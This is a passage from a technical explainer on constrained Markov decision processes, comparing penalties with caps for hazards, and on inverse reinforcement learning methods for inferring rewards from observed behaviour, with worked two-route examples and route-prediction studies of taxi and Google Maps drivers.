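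Altman, in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, worked out the linear programmes and multipliers for a broad class of constrained MDPs and showed that, under suitable conditions, the two approaches give the same best value. One of the programmes computes the best mixture of deterministic policies, which in the example is the coin toss between the routes. For long-run averages, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that with K constraints the agent never has to randomise in more than K states. For discounted rewards, *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* shows that a problem with M constraints requires at most M more actions than a deterministic policy uses. A single cap on accidents therefore adds at most one coin toss, however many states there are.

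### Why the right price can still give the wrong policy

Even after a planner has found the multiplier, putting it into the reward function and solving an ordinary MDP can fail. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) use a small example to show why in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions it monitors, and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability meets both requirements.

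Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for each moment at the base, with weights λ₁ and λ₂ for the two regions. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, which is the most the map allows, and has no reason to divide the other half evenly. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent always stays in that region. If both equal 1, every policy gets the same reward. The correct weights are therefore 1 and 1, but they do not help the planner find the policy.

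This situation is common. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, but the optimal policy in a constrained MDP often has to randomise. When it does, the reward function with the right multiplier must have several optimal policies, some of which may break the constraint.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues avoid this problem by continuing to change the weights while the agent acts. A weight rises when the agent falls short of the corresponding requirement and falls when the agent more than meets it, and the agent follows the best policy for the current weights. In the two-route example, the traveller starts with a penalty of zero and takes the short route. Each short trip exceeds the 5 per cent cap by 5 points on average, so the penalty gradually rises. Once it passes 30, the traveller takes the long route, which is 5 points under the cap, and the penalty gradually falls. The rises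 and falls are equal in size, so in the long run the traveller splits the trips evenly between the two routes.

At any moment the traveller is following one of the two pure policies, and neither solves the problem. Only the average over time does, so the designer can't stop the process and keep whatever policy is then in force. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run record of behaviour meets every requirement, and that its average reward falls short of the best possible by an amount that shrinks as the adjustments get smaller. The proof assumes that some policy meets all the requirements with room to spare. They tested the method on a simulated agent that had to monitor four regions for at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of the time, and it met all four requirements in each of 100 runs.

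Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, also use a changing penalty, to guide a learning agent towards a policy that meets the constraint. They remark that each set of penalty coefficients has a different optimal solution. A finite MDP has fewer distinct solutions than this suggests, because all the coefficients between two thresholds share one. Changing the penalty may therefore leave the solution unchanged, which is one reason tuning it by hand can be so frustrating.

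A penalty and a cap also have different effects when the road changes. The table compares a penalty of 50 with a cap of 5 per cent.

| Chance of an accident on the short route | Break-even penalty | Best policy with a penalty of 50 | Best policy with a 5% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | Long route | Short route on 25% of trips |
| 0.1 | 30 | Long route | Short route on 50% of trips |
| 0.02 | 190 | Short route | Short route on every trip |

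With the penalty, the overall accident rate rises from zero to 2 per cent when the road becomes safer. This is the right response if 50 is the designer's actual estimate of the harm. A designer who raises the penalty to 200 to bring the accident rate back down is really imposing a limit on that rate. They would do better to state the limit explicitly, because a penalty of 200 would no longer enforce it if p fell a little further.

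A cap also has a weakness, because it limits only the average risk over trips. The 5 per cent policy exposes half the travellers to a 10 per cent risk and the other half to none. If no trip may carry a risk above 5 per cent once the route is known, the coin toss is not allowed, and the best remaining policy is the long route, which earns 4 instead of 5.5.

### Hazards that no policy can rule out

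An infinite penalty, which a designer might choose for a harm that seems too severe for any finite one, works only if at least one route carries no risk of the hazard. In the two-route example, the long route is perfectly safe and keeps its value of 4. If it had a 1 per cent chance of ending in the hazard, both routes would be worth minus infinity, and the planner would have no basis for preferring a 1 per cent risk to a 10 per cent one.

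In *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012) study this problem for agents that must reach a goal at the lowest cost. A *dead end* is a state from which the agent cannot reach the goal, such as the bottom of a staircase for a robot on wheels. For problems where every policy has some chance of reaching a dead end, they give two ways to compare policies, one for when the penalty for failure is finite and one for when it is infinite.

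Their example of a failure with a price is a traveller who has bought an expensive concert ticket in another city and remembers it only on the day. A private jet would almost certainly arrive on time, while a cheap flight with a connection might not. Missing the concert costs no more than the ticket, so the cheap flight is the sensible choice. Here the planner can use a finite penalty D, but charging D only at dead ends leads to a paradox. Imagine a state whose single action costs ε(D + 1), reaches the goal with a small probability ε, and otherwise leads to a dead end. Its expected cost is

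ε(D + 1) + (1 − ε)D = D + ε,

so it comes out worse than a dead end even though the agent might still succeed from there. Raising D doesn't help, because the excess is always ε. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent give up and pay D in any state where carrying on would cost at least that much. This amounts to adding an action that ends the task at a price of D, and ordinary value iteration can then solve the problem.

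They use climbing Everest as an example of a task where no finite penalty is large enough for failure. Here they rank policies by the probability of reaching the goal, and use cost only to choose among policies that are equally likely to succeed. They average the cost over only the runs that reach the goal, because including failed runs would make it infinite. If the long route succeeds 99 per cent of the time and the short route 90 per cent, this rule picks the long route.

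Kolobov and colleagues prove that there is always a threshold above which a finite penalty gives the same optimal policies as the ranking rule. In the modified example, the short route is worth 7 − 0.1C and the long one 3.9 − 0.01C, so the threshold is 3.1/0.09, or about 34. At or below the threshold, the penalty may fail to separate policies with very different risks. In one of their examples, the penalty D is 4, so an action that costs 1 and fails half the time ties with an action that costs 3 and never fails, because 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.

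They know of no principled way to choose a penalty above the threshold, though they found it easy to guess one by looking at the problem. On 21 benchmark problems, a penalty of 500 always produced a policy optimal under both criteria. Solving the problems with this penalty was at least ten times as fast as applying the ranking rule directly.

A guess of this kind can fail when a slightly safer route is much longer. If a third route takes 100 steps and has a 0.9 per cent risk, the ranking rule selects it because it is the safest of the three, adding 94 steps to reduce the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. A finite penalty would have to exceed 93,990 to produce the same choice. With a penalty of 500, the planner stays with the six-step route, which most people would probably prefer.

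The disagreement in this case is a reason to doubt the ranking rule as well as the guess. Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, argues that insisting on the lowest possible failure probability can make policies overly conservative, and that the link between a finite penalty and the resulting failure probability is unclear. Otsubo instead lets the designer set an acceptable failure probability and then finds the lowest-cost policy within it. The solution is a random choice among deterministic policies, like the coin toss between the two routes. With a limit of 1 per cent, the planner would take the six-step route every time.

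### Strict limits and learning by trial and error

All of this assumes that the planner has a model and can calculate what each policy leads to. When an agent has to learn this from experience, strict limits can stop it from learning anything useful. Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025), in *HASARD*, tested this with six tasks built on the video game Doom, in which the agent sees only the picture on the screen. In one task it collects items while avoiding lava, and in another it climbs down into a cave without falling too far. Each task has a score for the objective and a separate count of safety costs.

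One of the learners they tested uses the fixed penalty, treating costs as negative rewards. In the cave task, raising the weight on costs from 0.1 to 0.5 barely changed the average cost, from 408 to 399. The cost then fell to 2.3 at a weight of 1 and to 1.2 at a weight of 2. This is the pattern of flat stretches and jumps expected from the two-route example. The pattern was less clear in a shooting task where the agent had to spare bystanders. There the cost fell more gradually over the same four weights, from 41 to 33, 25 and 9. In a third task, where the agent picks up health items and avoids harmful ones, a weight of 2 cut the cost to almost nothing, but the score also fell to zero because the agent had stopped collecting items.

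Tomilin and colleagues compared a fixed penalty with learners that adjust the penalty to meet a given cost limit. A basic version, which updates a Lagrange multiplier, stayed close to the limits but fluctuated around them and often had the lowest scores. A version with a more refined controller met the limits consistently and usually scored better. The fixed penalty sometimes beat them all, as on the easiest level of the cave task, but finding a weight that satisfies a given limit requires trial and error.

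They then made the limits absolute, so that a single violation ended the run or wiped out most of the agent's progress. The table gives average scores on the easiest level for a learner that ignores safety costs, one with a fixed penalty and one with an adjusted multiplier.

| Task | Ignores costs | Fixed penalty | Adjusted multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying weapons within a weight limit | 13.97 | 5.19 | 0.01 |
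| Collecting items near lava | 15.47 | 0.65 | 1.15 |
| Collecting health items | 18.09 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Shooting targets near bystanders | 10.12 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Descending into a cave | 38.40 | 37.00 | 194.4 |
| Detonating barrels near bystanders | 3.73 | 0.67 | 0.03 |

The two safety-minded learners mostly ended up doing almost nothing, except in the cave, where the one with the adjusted multiplier learned to reach the bottom without falling. The other two learners jumped and took damage, which ended their runs early, so they earned only the reward for the first drop.

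The limits could be met despite these low scores, because Tomilin and colleagues designed the tasks so that an agent can always avoid the costs. But when every mistake ends the episode, it is hard for the agent to find a policy that is both safe and useful, since it discovers early that doing nothing is safe. A planner with a model doesn't have this difficulty. Given a cap of zero in the original two-route example, it calculates that the long route is safe and worth 4, and takes it. For learners, Tomilin and colleagues suggest starting with a generous cost limit and gradually reducing it to zero, but they haven't tested this.

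One result from the weapons task suggests another approach. Exceeding the weight limit made the agent drop everything it was carrying, and even the learner that ignored safety costs learnt to leave the heavy weapons behind. Losing the weapons reduced the agent's reward for the task itself, so nobody had to decide how large a separate penalty should be.

### Signs of a wrong penalty

A badly chosen penalty usually shows up in the agent's behaviour, and different symptoms call for different changes.

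| What the designer sees | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes risky shortcuts | The penalty is below break-even | Calculate the break-even penalty and go above it if the harm justifies that, or set a cap |
| The agent ends the task early, even in a bad state | Steps cost too much relative to the goal | Lower the step cost or raise the goal reward |
| The agent never finishes | Ordinary states pay a positive reward | Make every step cost something |
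| The agent freezes or makes long detours to avoid tiny risks | The penalty is too large relative to step costs, or a learner met a strict limit too early | Lower the penalty, or begin with a looser limit and tighten it |
| Changing the penalty has no effect | The old and new penalties lie between the same two thresholds | Find where the next-best policy takes over |
| A tiny change reverses the behaviour | The penalty is close to a threshold | Use a cap if the aim is something in between |
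| All policies look equally bad | The penalty is infinite and no policy avoids the hazard entirely | Use a finite penalty, rank policies by their chance of success, or cap the failure probability |
| Accidents return after a change to the map or the step cost | The break-even penalty has moved | Recalculate it, or use a cap if the aim is a fixed accident rate |

A planner with a model can look for most of these problems before the agent acts. It can compute how often the chosen policy enters each hazardous state, then repeat the calculation with the penalty halved and doubled. If the policy stays the same, a moderate error in the penalty doesn't matter. If it changes, the designer knows which threshold is nearby and can estimate the harm more carefully. This check can't catch a hazard that the designer left out of the model. It also needs a starting penalty, which the designer may have to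 infer from how careful people are around the hazard.

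## Inferring the reward from observed behaviour

A traveller who takes six steps to avoid a hazard, when two would have reached the destination, gives some evidence of how bad the hazard is. But many reward functions usually explain the same behaviour equally well, and the main methods of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) differ in how they choose among them.

### From recorded trips to a plan

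The planner begins by collecting *trajectories*, the records of a demonstrator's states and actions. As Arora and Doshi note in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), trajectories are much easier to get than a complete policy, which would also cover situations the demonstrator never encountered. The records usually need cleaning. In a study of taxi drivers described below, the researchers discarded about 30 per cent of the trips because they were too short, too circular or too noisy. A circular trip may be a GPS fault or a driver looking for a passenger, so cleaning the data involves guessing what the driver wanted.

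Inferring a reward from choices also requires a transition model, because the planner has to know where the rejected actions would have led. A road map provides this for drivers, but in other problems the planner has to estimate the transition probabilities from data, and errors in them can distort the inferred reward. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) calculates how much data is enough for the inferred reward to make the observed policy optimal under the true probabilities. The amount grows with the inverse square of the margin by which the observed actions are better than the others, so if two actions tie, no finite amount is enough. The guarantee is very cautious. For ten equally accessible states, four actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and a margin of 0.1, it requires about 400 billion samples for 95 per cent confidence.

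The planner also has to decide what the reward may depend on. It could allow a separate number for every state, but then evidence about one icy bend has no bearing on the next. The usual alternative is a weighted sum,

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s),

where each *feature* φ is a measurable property of the state, such as the type of road. A short record can then determine the weights fairly well, and they apply to roads the demonstrator never used. The drawback is that the method can't detect a motive that the features leave out. For drivers, travel time alone would be a poor choice of feature. Kim, Kang and Sohn (2026), in *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories*, cite studies in which only 40 to 60 per cent of travellers took the fastest route, even after allowing for congestion.

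In the two-route example, the features are steps (weight −1), arrivals (weight 10) and entries into the hazard (weight −C). In most of the calculations below, the first two weights are known and only C has to be inferred.

The remaining choices are a *behaviour model*, which links the reward to the demonstrator's actions, and a fitting method. The planner can then use any standard planning method with the fitted reward. Copying the demonstrator's policy would skip this planning step, but Barnes and colleagues (2023) note in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* that a route-finding policy needs an entry for every combination of location and destination, while a single set of road costs works for all destinations.

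### Three models of how people choose

The simplest behaviour model, exact optimality, assumes that the demonstrator always takes a best action. Each observation then gives an inequality that the reward must satisfy. At p = 0.1, one trip on the long route implies 4 ≥ 7 − 0.1C, so C is at least 30. Inequalities are easy to work with, but this model doesn't allow for mistakes. If the same traveller takes the short route once, C must be exactly 30. In larger problems, a few careless actions can leave only degenerate solutions, such as a reward of zero everywhere.

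A second model assumes that the demonstrator can make mistakes, and that larger mistakes are rarer. The probability of taking action a in state s is proportional to exp(αQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the value of taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. The parameter α measures how reliable the demonstrator is. Choices are random at α = 0 and become closer to optimal as α grows. With α = 1, a traveller choosing between two routes is about 2.7 times as likely to take the better one if its value is 1 higher, and about 20 times as likely if its value is 3 higher.

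The third model applies the same idea to whole paths, making a path's probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) compare it with the action model using three paths from A to B with equal total reward, two of which start out together and divide later. The path model gives each path a probability of one third, whereas the action model gives the separate path a half and the other two a quarter each, because it splits the probability at each junction. On the way back from B to A, the junctions come in a different order, so the action model's probabilities change.

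Ziebart and colleagues consider this a defect of the action model, in which the best path may not even be the most probable. But the path model has trouble with overlapping routes. If two paths differ only in which of two neighbouring motorway exits they take, most people would call them one option, but the path model counts them as two. Kim and colleagues cite this kind of overlap as a reason for abandoning such models.

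In both noisy models, the size of the rewards also affects how often the demonstrator makes mistakes. Multiplying every reward by 100 doesn't change the best policy, but it turns a demonstrator who often makes mistakes into one who almost never does.

### Ng and Russell's linear programme

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell assume exact optimality and begin with the case where the planner knows the demonstrator's whole policy. Call the action it takes in each state a₁. As in policy iteration, the values under this policy are V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where P₁ is the table of transition probabilities for a₁. The policy is optimal if, in every state, a₁ leads to next states at least as valuable on average as those of any other action a, which means that P₁V ≥ PₐV. Substituting the formula for V gives

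(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0.

The inequalities are linear in R, which is the only unknown. The four-by-three grid has nine ordinary squares with three rejected moves on each, which gives 27 inequalities.

A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all of them, so the planner needs a rule for picking something more useful. If G(s, a) is the left-hand side for state s and action a, the linear programme is to maximise

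Σₛ minₐ G(s, a) − λ Σₛ |R(s)|,

subject to G(s, a) ≥ 0 and |R(s)| ≤ Rmax, with the minimum taken over the rejected actions. The first term favours rewards that make even the second-best action clearly worse. The second favours small rewards and tends to set most of them to zero. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes both terms as heuristics and notes that Ng and Russell expected others to work too.

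In the two-route example, the inferred penalty depends heavily on these heuristics. Suppose the demonstrator takes the long route. The margin between the routes is 0.1C − 3, so the programme maximises 0.1C − 3 − λC for C between 30 and Rmax. The solution is C = Rmax if λ is below 0.1, and C = 30 if λ is above 0.1. At C = 30 the routes tie, so the planner is indifferent between them. With an Rmax of 1,000, the inferred penalty is therefore either 30 or 1,000, depending on λ, which is unrelated to the traveller.

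Komanduru and Honorio instead look for the smallest rewards that give every observed action a margin of at least 1. In this example, with the other two weights held fixed, this rule gives C = 40. That value at least makes the long route strictly better, but it also depends on the rule, since a margin of 2 would give 50. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) call the set of all rewards that explain the behaviour the "feasible set", which the next section examines.

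Ng and Russell also give a version for the more realistic case in which the planner has only trajectories. It starts with a random policy and finds reward weights under which the demonstrator's trajectories earn more reward than that policy. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the set of policies to compare with the demonstrator's, and repeats.

### Matching what the demonstrator does

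Abbeel and Ng developed this loop into a method with a guarantee. For each policy π they define the *feature expectations*

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …],

a list of how much of each feature the agent can expect to collect. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value of a policy is w · μ(π), the weights times the feature expectations. Without discounting, the feature expectations of the two routes are the expected counts of steps, arrivals and accidents given earlier: (6, 1, 0) for the long route and (2, 0.9, 0.1) for the short one.

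The guarantee follows from this formula. If a learner's feature expectations are within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, their values differ by at most ε times the length of the true weight vector. Abbeel and Ng scale the rewards so that this length is at most 1. The learner's value is then within ε of the demonstrator's whatever the true weights are, so the learner doesn't need to know them.

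To find such a policy, the algorithm starts with an arbitrary one. In each round it finds the weight vector of length at most 1 under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy found so far by the largest margin. If that margin is at most ε, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the policies found so far.

Suppose again that the demonstrator takes the long route. The algorithm now has to find all three weights, and it starts with the short route. The demonstrator's feature expectations minus the algorithm's are (4, 0.1, −0.1). The weights that maximise the difference in expected reward point in the same direction as this vector, so the first guess is a reward of about 1 for each step, 0.025 for arriving and −0.025 for an accident. The best policy under this guess is the long route, because it has more steps. This policy matches the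 demonstrator exactly, so the algorithm stops.

The inferred reward is implausible, since it describes a traveller who loves walking and hardly minds an accident. Yet the learner now behaves exactly like the demonstrator, so it earns as much as the demonstrator under the true reward, whether C is 50 or 500. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that their algorithm may never recover the true reward. The guarantee applies only to the environment in which the demonstrator acted. If the short route became safe, a learner with these weights would still take the long one.

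Often no single policy matches the demonstrator. If the traveller takes each route half the time, the learner can toss a coin at the start of each trip to choose a route, which averages the feature expectations of the two routes. Abbeel and Ng find the best mixture by solving a small optimisation problem. Alternatively, a person can inspect the policies the algorithm found and pick one that looks acceptable. With k features, they never need to inspect more than k + 1 policies.

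The number of demonstrations needed depends on the number of features, not on the number of states. To come within ε of the demonstrator with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

trajectories. With three features, γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, the largest possible value is 10, and coming within 1 of the demonstrator with 95 per cent confidence takes about 2,900 trajectories. If the features don't capture the true reward exactly, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest error. It is also relative to the demonstrator, so a learner that matches a reckless traveller will be equally reckless.

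### Maximum entropy

Many mixtures of policies can match the same feature expectations, and Abbeel and Ng's method has no principle for choosing among them. Ziebart and colleagues choose the probability distribution over paths that has the highest *entropy*, which means that it spreads the probability as evenly as the matching condition allows. This avoids adding preferences for which the record gives no evidence. The solution turns out to be the path model of behaviour,

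P(path) = exp(θ · f) / Z,

where f lists the feature counts along the path, θ contains the reward weights and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To fit the weights, the planner adjusts them step by step to make the recorded trips more probable. Each step moves the weights in the direction of the demonstrator's average feature counts minus the counts the model predicts. If the model predicts more accidents than the demonstrator has, the penalty for accidents goes up. When the counts agree, the fit is finished, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies. If each action has only one possible outcome, the fitting cannot get stuck at a local maximum that is not the best overall.

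The planner predicts the counts in two passes because there are too many paths to list. A backward pass from the destination, much like value iteration, computes the probability of each action in each state. A forward pass from the start then uses these probabilities to compute how often the agent visits each state.

For problems with chance outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that multiplies the exponential of each path's total reward by the probability of the chance events along it. They warn that it assumes chance has only a limited effect on behaviour, and the two-route example badly violates that assumption. The safe outcome of the short route has a total reward of 8 and a probability of 0.9, so it contributes 0.9e⁸, or about 2,683. The long route contributes e⁴, or about 55. The model averages the exponentials of the rewards instead of the rewards themselves, and an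 exponential can't be negative, so a disaster can't offset the safe outcome's contribution. The model therefore gives the long route a probability of at most 2 per cent, even if C is a million.

A later version of the method, known as maximum causal entropy, fixes this by averaging over chance first. It replaces the max in the Bellman equation with a softer operation:

V(s) = log Σₐ exp(R(s, a) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)).

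Tran and colleagues point out that transport economists use the same recursion in a model of route choice called recursive logit. In the two-route example, the recursion gives odds of exp(0.1C − 3) in favour of the long route. If a traveller takes the long route on nine trips out of ten, the odds are 9 and the fitted penalty C is about 52. If the fit started at C = 30, the model would predict an even split between the routes and 0.05 accidents per trip. The traveller's choices imply only 0.01, so the fit would raise C until the two figures matched.

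If the traveller takes the long route every time, however, a higher C always makes the record slightly more probable, so the best estimate is infinite. The planner can prevent this by penalising large weights, as in the linear programme, or by specifying in advance which penalties are plausible.

### A probability for every reward

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take the second course and don't try to find a single answer. The planner starts with a *prior*, which gives a probability to each possible reward before any observations. It then multiplies each of these by the probability of the recorded actions under that reward, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Ramachandran and Amir use the action model of behaviour, so the *posterior* is

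P(R | record) ∝ P(R) × Π exp(αQ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(αQ(s, b)),

where the product runs over the recorded actions, the sum runs over all the actions b available in each state, and the Q values are those for reward R.

Suppose the planner knows that C is 10, 100 or 350 and considers the three equally likely. With p = 0.1 and α = 1, the short route is worth 6, −3 or −28, and the long route is worth 4 in every case. The chance that the traveller takes the long route is

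e⁴ / (e⁴ + e^(7 − 0.1C)),

which is 0.119 for C = 10, 0.999 for C = 100 and practically 1 for C = 350. If the planner sees one trip on the long route, the posterior probabilities are these numbers divided by their sum, 2.118. They come to about 0.056, 0.472 and 0.472.

| Observed trips | C = 10 | C = 100 | C = 350 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| One long | 0.056 | 0.472 | 0.472 |
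| Ten long | Below 0.001 | 0.498 | 0.502 |
| One long, one short | 0.991 | 0.009 | Below 0.001 |
| One long, with α = 0.1 | 0.217 | 0.321 | 0.462 |

A single long trip nearly rules out the low penalty but barely helps distinguish a penalty of 100 from one of 350, since a traveller facing either would almost never take the short route. It would take about 760 long trips in a row to make 350 twice as likely as 100.

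A single short trip, however, reverses the conclusion. If C is 100, the probability of a short trip under the model is only about 1 in 1,100, so the planner infers that C is almost certainly 10. That would be a serious error if the traveller had just missed a turning. A later section covers demonstrators who err in ways the behaviour model doesn't allow for.

In the last row of the table, the planner assumes a much less reliable traveller, and one long trip separates 100 from 350 better than ten did before. This is because a nearly perfect traveller's choices show only which option is better, whereas the choices of a traveller who often takes the worse option also show how much worse it is. The comparison between 100 and 350 therefore depends almost entirely on the value of α, which the planner has to assume or estimate separately.

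The prior also affects the result. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for a planner with no other information, one concentrated near zero if most states probably don't matter, and one with peaks at both ends of the reward range for tasks with a few important goals. They prove that when the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's linear programme finds the most probable reward under a prior concentrated near zero. But the posterior often has several separate peaks, as it does here at 100 and 350, and then the most probable reward represents it poorly. A later section covers how to plan with such a posterior.

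A reward function for a thousand states has a thousand unknown numbers, so there are too many possible rewards to list. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, instead draws samples from the posterior. At each step it proposes a small change to one of the numbers, then accepts or rejects the change based on how probable the observed behaviour is under the new reward. Over time it visits each reward roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. Ramachandran and Amir tested it on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states and two kinds of imperfect demonstrator, one that had not finished learning and one that looked only a few steps ahead. The inferred rewards were closer to the true ones than those from Ng and Russell's method, and the resulting policies lost less value.

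### Planning inside the fitting loop

Checking whether a candidate reward explains the observed behaviour usually requires computing how an agent with that reward would act. Most inverse reinforcement learning methods therefore solve a planning problem repeatedly.

| Method | Behaviour model | Result | Planning during the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programme | Exact optimality | One reward function | None if the whole policy is known, otherwise one problem per round |
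| Feature matching | None needed for the guarantee | A policy or a mixture of policies | One problem per round |
| Maximum entropy | Noisy choice between paths | Reward weights and a probability for each path | A backward and a forward pass for each adjustment |
| Bayesian | Noisy choice between actions | A probability for each reward | A few rounds of policy iteration whenever a new sample changes the best policy |

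PolicyWalk saves time by keeping the best policy for the current reward and starting policy iteration from it when the reward changes. A small change usually leaves that policy optimal or nearly so. Still, the repeated planning makes IRL much slower than ordinary planning on large problems. Road networks are among the largest of these problems, and researchers have tested IRL on them more thoroughly than on almost any others.

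### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues developed the maximum-entropy method to model drivers. They collected GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. Their MDP had over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 turns as actions. The reward was a weighted sum of 22 features describing road type, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn. After cleaning the data, they fitted the weights to a fifth of the trips and tried to predict the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points.

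The method was compared with three others. The first picks the fastest route. The second, maximum margin planning, looks for a reward under which the recorded route scores higher than all others by a margin. The third uses the action model of behaviour.

| Method | Average share of the route predicted correctly | Trips with at least 90% of the route correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
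| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action model, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The improvements over the other methods are statistically significant. Most of the gain over the fastest route comes from inferring costs at all, since the action model achieves most of it and the path model adds only about two points. Almost half the trips still departed from the prediction for more than a tenth of their length. Some of these departures may be due to the drivers' knowledge of that day's traffic, which the 22 features leave out.

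In a companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), the same researchers used the drivers' inferred preferences to predict the next turn, the route to a known destination, and the destination when only the first part of the trip was known.

### Google Maps

Barnes and colleagues at Google applied IRL to a road network with 200 million states. They fitted the model to 110 million trips and tested it on another 10 million, all from a two-week period. To make the repeated planning feasible, they divided the world into regions and fitted each separately. They also merged stretches of road where the driver has no choice to make. This and some related compression made fitting 2.7 times as fast. Fitting the global model still took the equivalent of 1.4 years on a single graphics processor, with the work spread over many machines.

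Barnes and colleagues' method, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, combines the behaviour models. It assumes that a driver chooses noisily among all paths for the next H steps and follows the best path after that. With H = 0 it reduces to maximum margin planning, with H = 1 to the action model, and with unlimited H to the path model. The most accurate setting was H = 10, which also made fitting 70 per cent faster than the standard maximum-entropy method. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan this way, considering the nearby options carefully and the rest of the trip only roughly.

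The table gives the share of car trips in nine metropolitan areas for which the predicted route exactly matched the driver's. The simple reward is a weighted sum of features, and the rich one combines a neural network with a separate adjustment for every road segment.

| Method | Simple reward | Rich reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 42.4% | 46.8% |
| Action model | 45.2% | 49.9% |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2% | 50.1% |
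| Receding horizon, H = 10 | 45.5% | 50.3% |

The fastest route was right for 40.3 per cent of the trips. Adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads raised this to 42.7 per cent, slightly more than maximum margin planning achieved with a simple reward. Allowing for noise in the drivers' choices added about three points, and the rich reward added between four and five. The three noisy models differed by less than half a point. Barnes and colleagues call their method's advantage statistically significant, but they use a p-value threshold of 0.122, which is more lenient than the usual 0.05.

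Worldwide, the new method predicted 49.6 per cent of car trips exactly, compared with 42.8 per cent for the hand-tuned penalties, a relative improvement of 15.9 per cent. The paper also reports a relative improvement of 24.1 per cent for mopeds and scooters in the smaller test areas.

These results are strong evidence that IRL can predict routes at a very large scale, but weaker evidence about what drivers want. The trips came from people using the app's navigation, and drivers who follow its directions reproduce the app's existing route choices. The rich reward also corrects errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map listed a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the fitting compensated with a large bonus for driving through the gate. The bonus improves the directions, but drivers don't value going through the gate for its own sake. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge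 that some learned rewards don't reflect real preferences.

### Recent work on individual travellers

Both studies fit one set of preferences to many drivers, whereas Kim and colleagues estimate the costs that each driver perceives on a particular trip. A neural network predicts these costs from information about the driver, the trip and the traffic, and a standard algorithm finds the lowest-cost path. Training adjusts the network to bring that path closer to the one the driver took. Kim and colleagues thus return to the assumption that drivers choose exactly optimally, and they explain differences between drivers by different perceptions instead of noisy choices. They report that the method reproduces routes better than the existing models they tested.

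A much smaller study suggests that IRL can also work with little data when the reward has few weights. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) fits a maximum-entropy model to 900 recorded moments from ten pairs of people driving small vehicles side by side. For each moment, a planner generates a set of possible movements over the next three seconds, and the one closest to what the driver did is treated as the driver's choice. Because this set is generated in advance, fitting the reward does not require repeated planning. The researchers fitted the model ten times, each time leaving out one pair and predicting that pair's choices. On a scale where 1 is the top of the ranking and 0.5 is chance, the actual choice scored 0.898 on average and at least 0.848 for every pair. The preferences seem to carry over from one person to another, at least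 for this task.

Kim and colleagues' model is far more flexible, and many different sets of road costs lead to the same lowest-cost path. To choose one set, they penalise costs that stray far from average travel times. This keeps the costs in a sensible range, but we can't confirm from a driver's route that the costs of the roads they avoided are right.

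## What behaviour leaves open and what carries over to a new environment

The *feasible reward set* contains every reward function that fits the observed behaviour under a given behaviour model. Suppose the step cost and the arrival reward are known. If an exactly optimal traveller takes the long route at p = 0.1, the set contains every reward function with a penalty C of 30 or more. Most of the methods described so far return a single member of the set, but *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a recent shift towards learning the whole set.

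Every reward function that fits the traveller's behaviour makes the observed route optimal in the original environment. When the transition probabilities change, two reward functions that fitted equally well can make opposite routes optimal.

### Changes to the reward that behaviour doesn't reveal

If the demonstrator is assumed to be exactly optimal, any constant reward, including zero, fits any behaviour. A reward that gives 1 for the action the demonstrator takes in each state and 0 for every other action also makes the demonstrator's policy optimal, but an agent that plans with it in a new environment repeats the old actions.

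Rescaling every reward is harmless, because it leaves the best route unchanged on this road and on any other.

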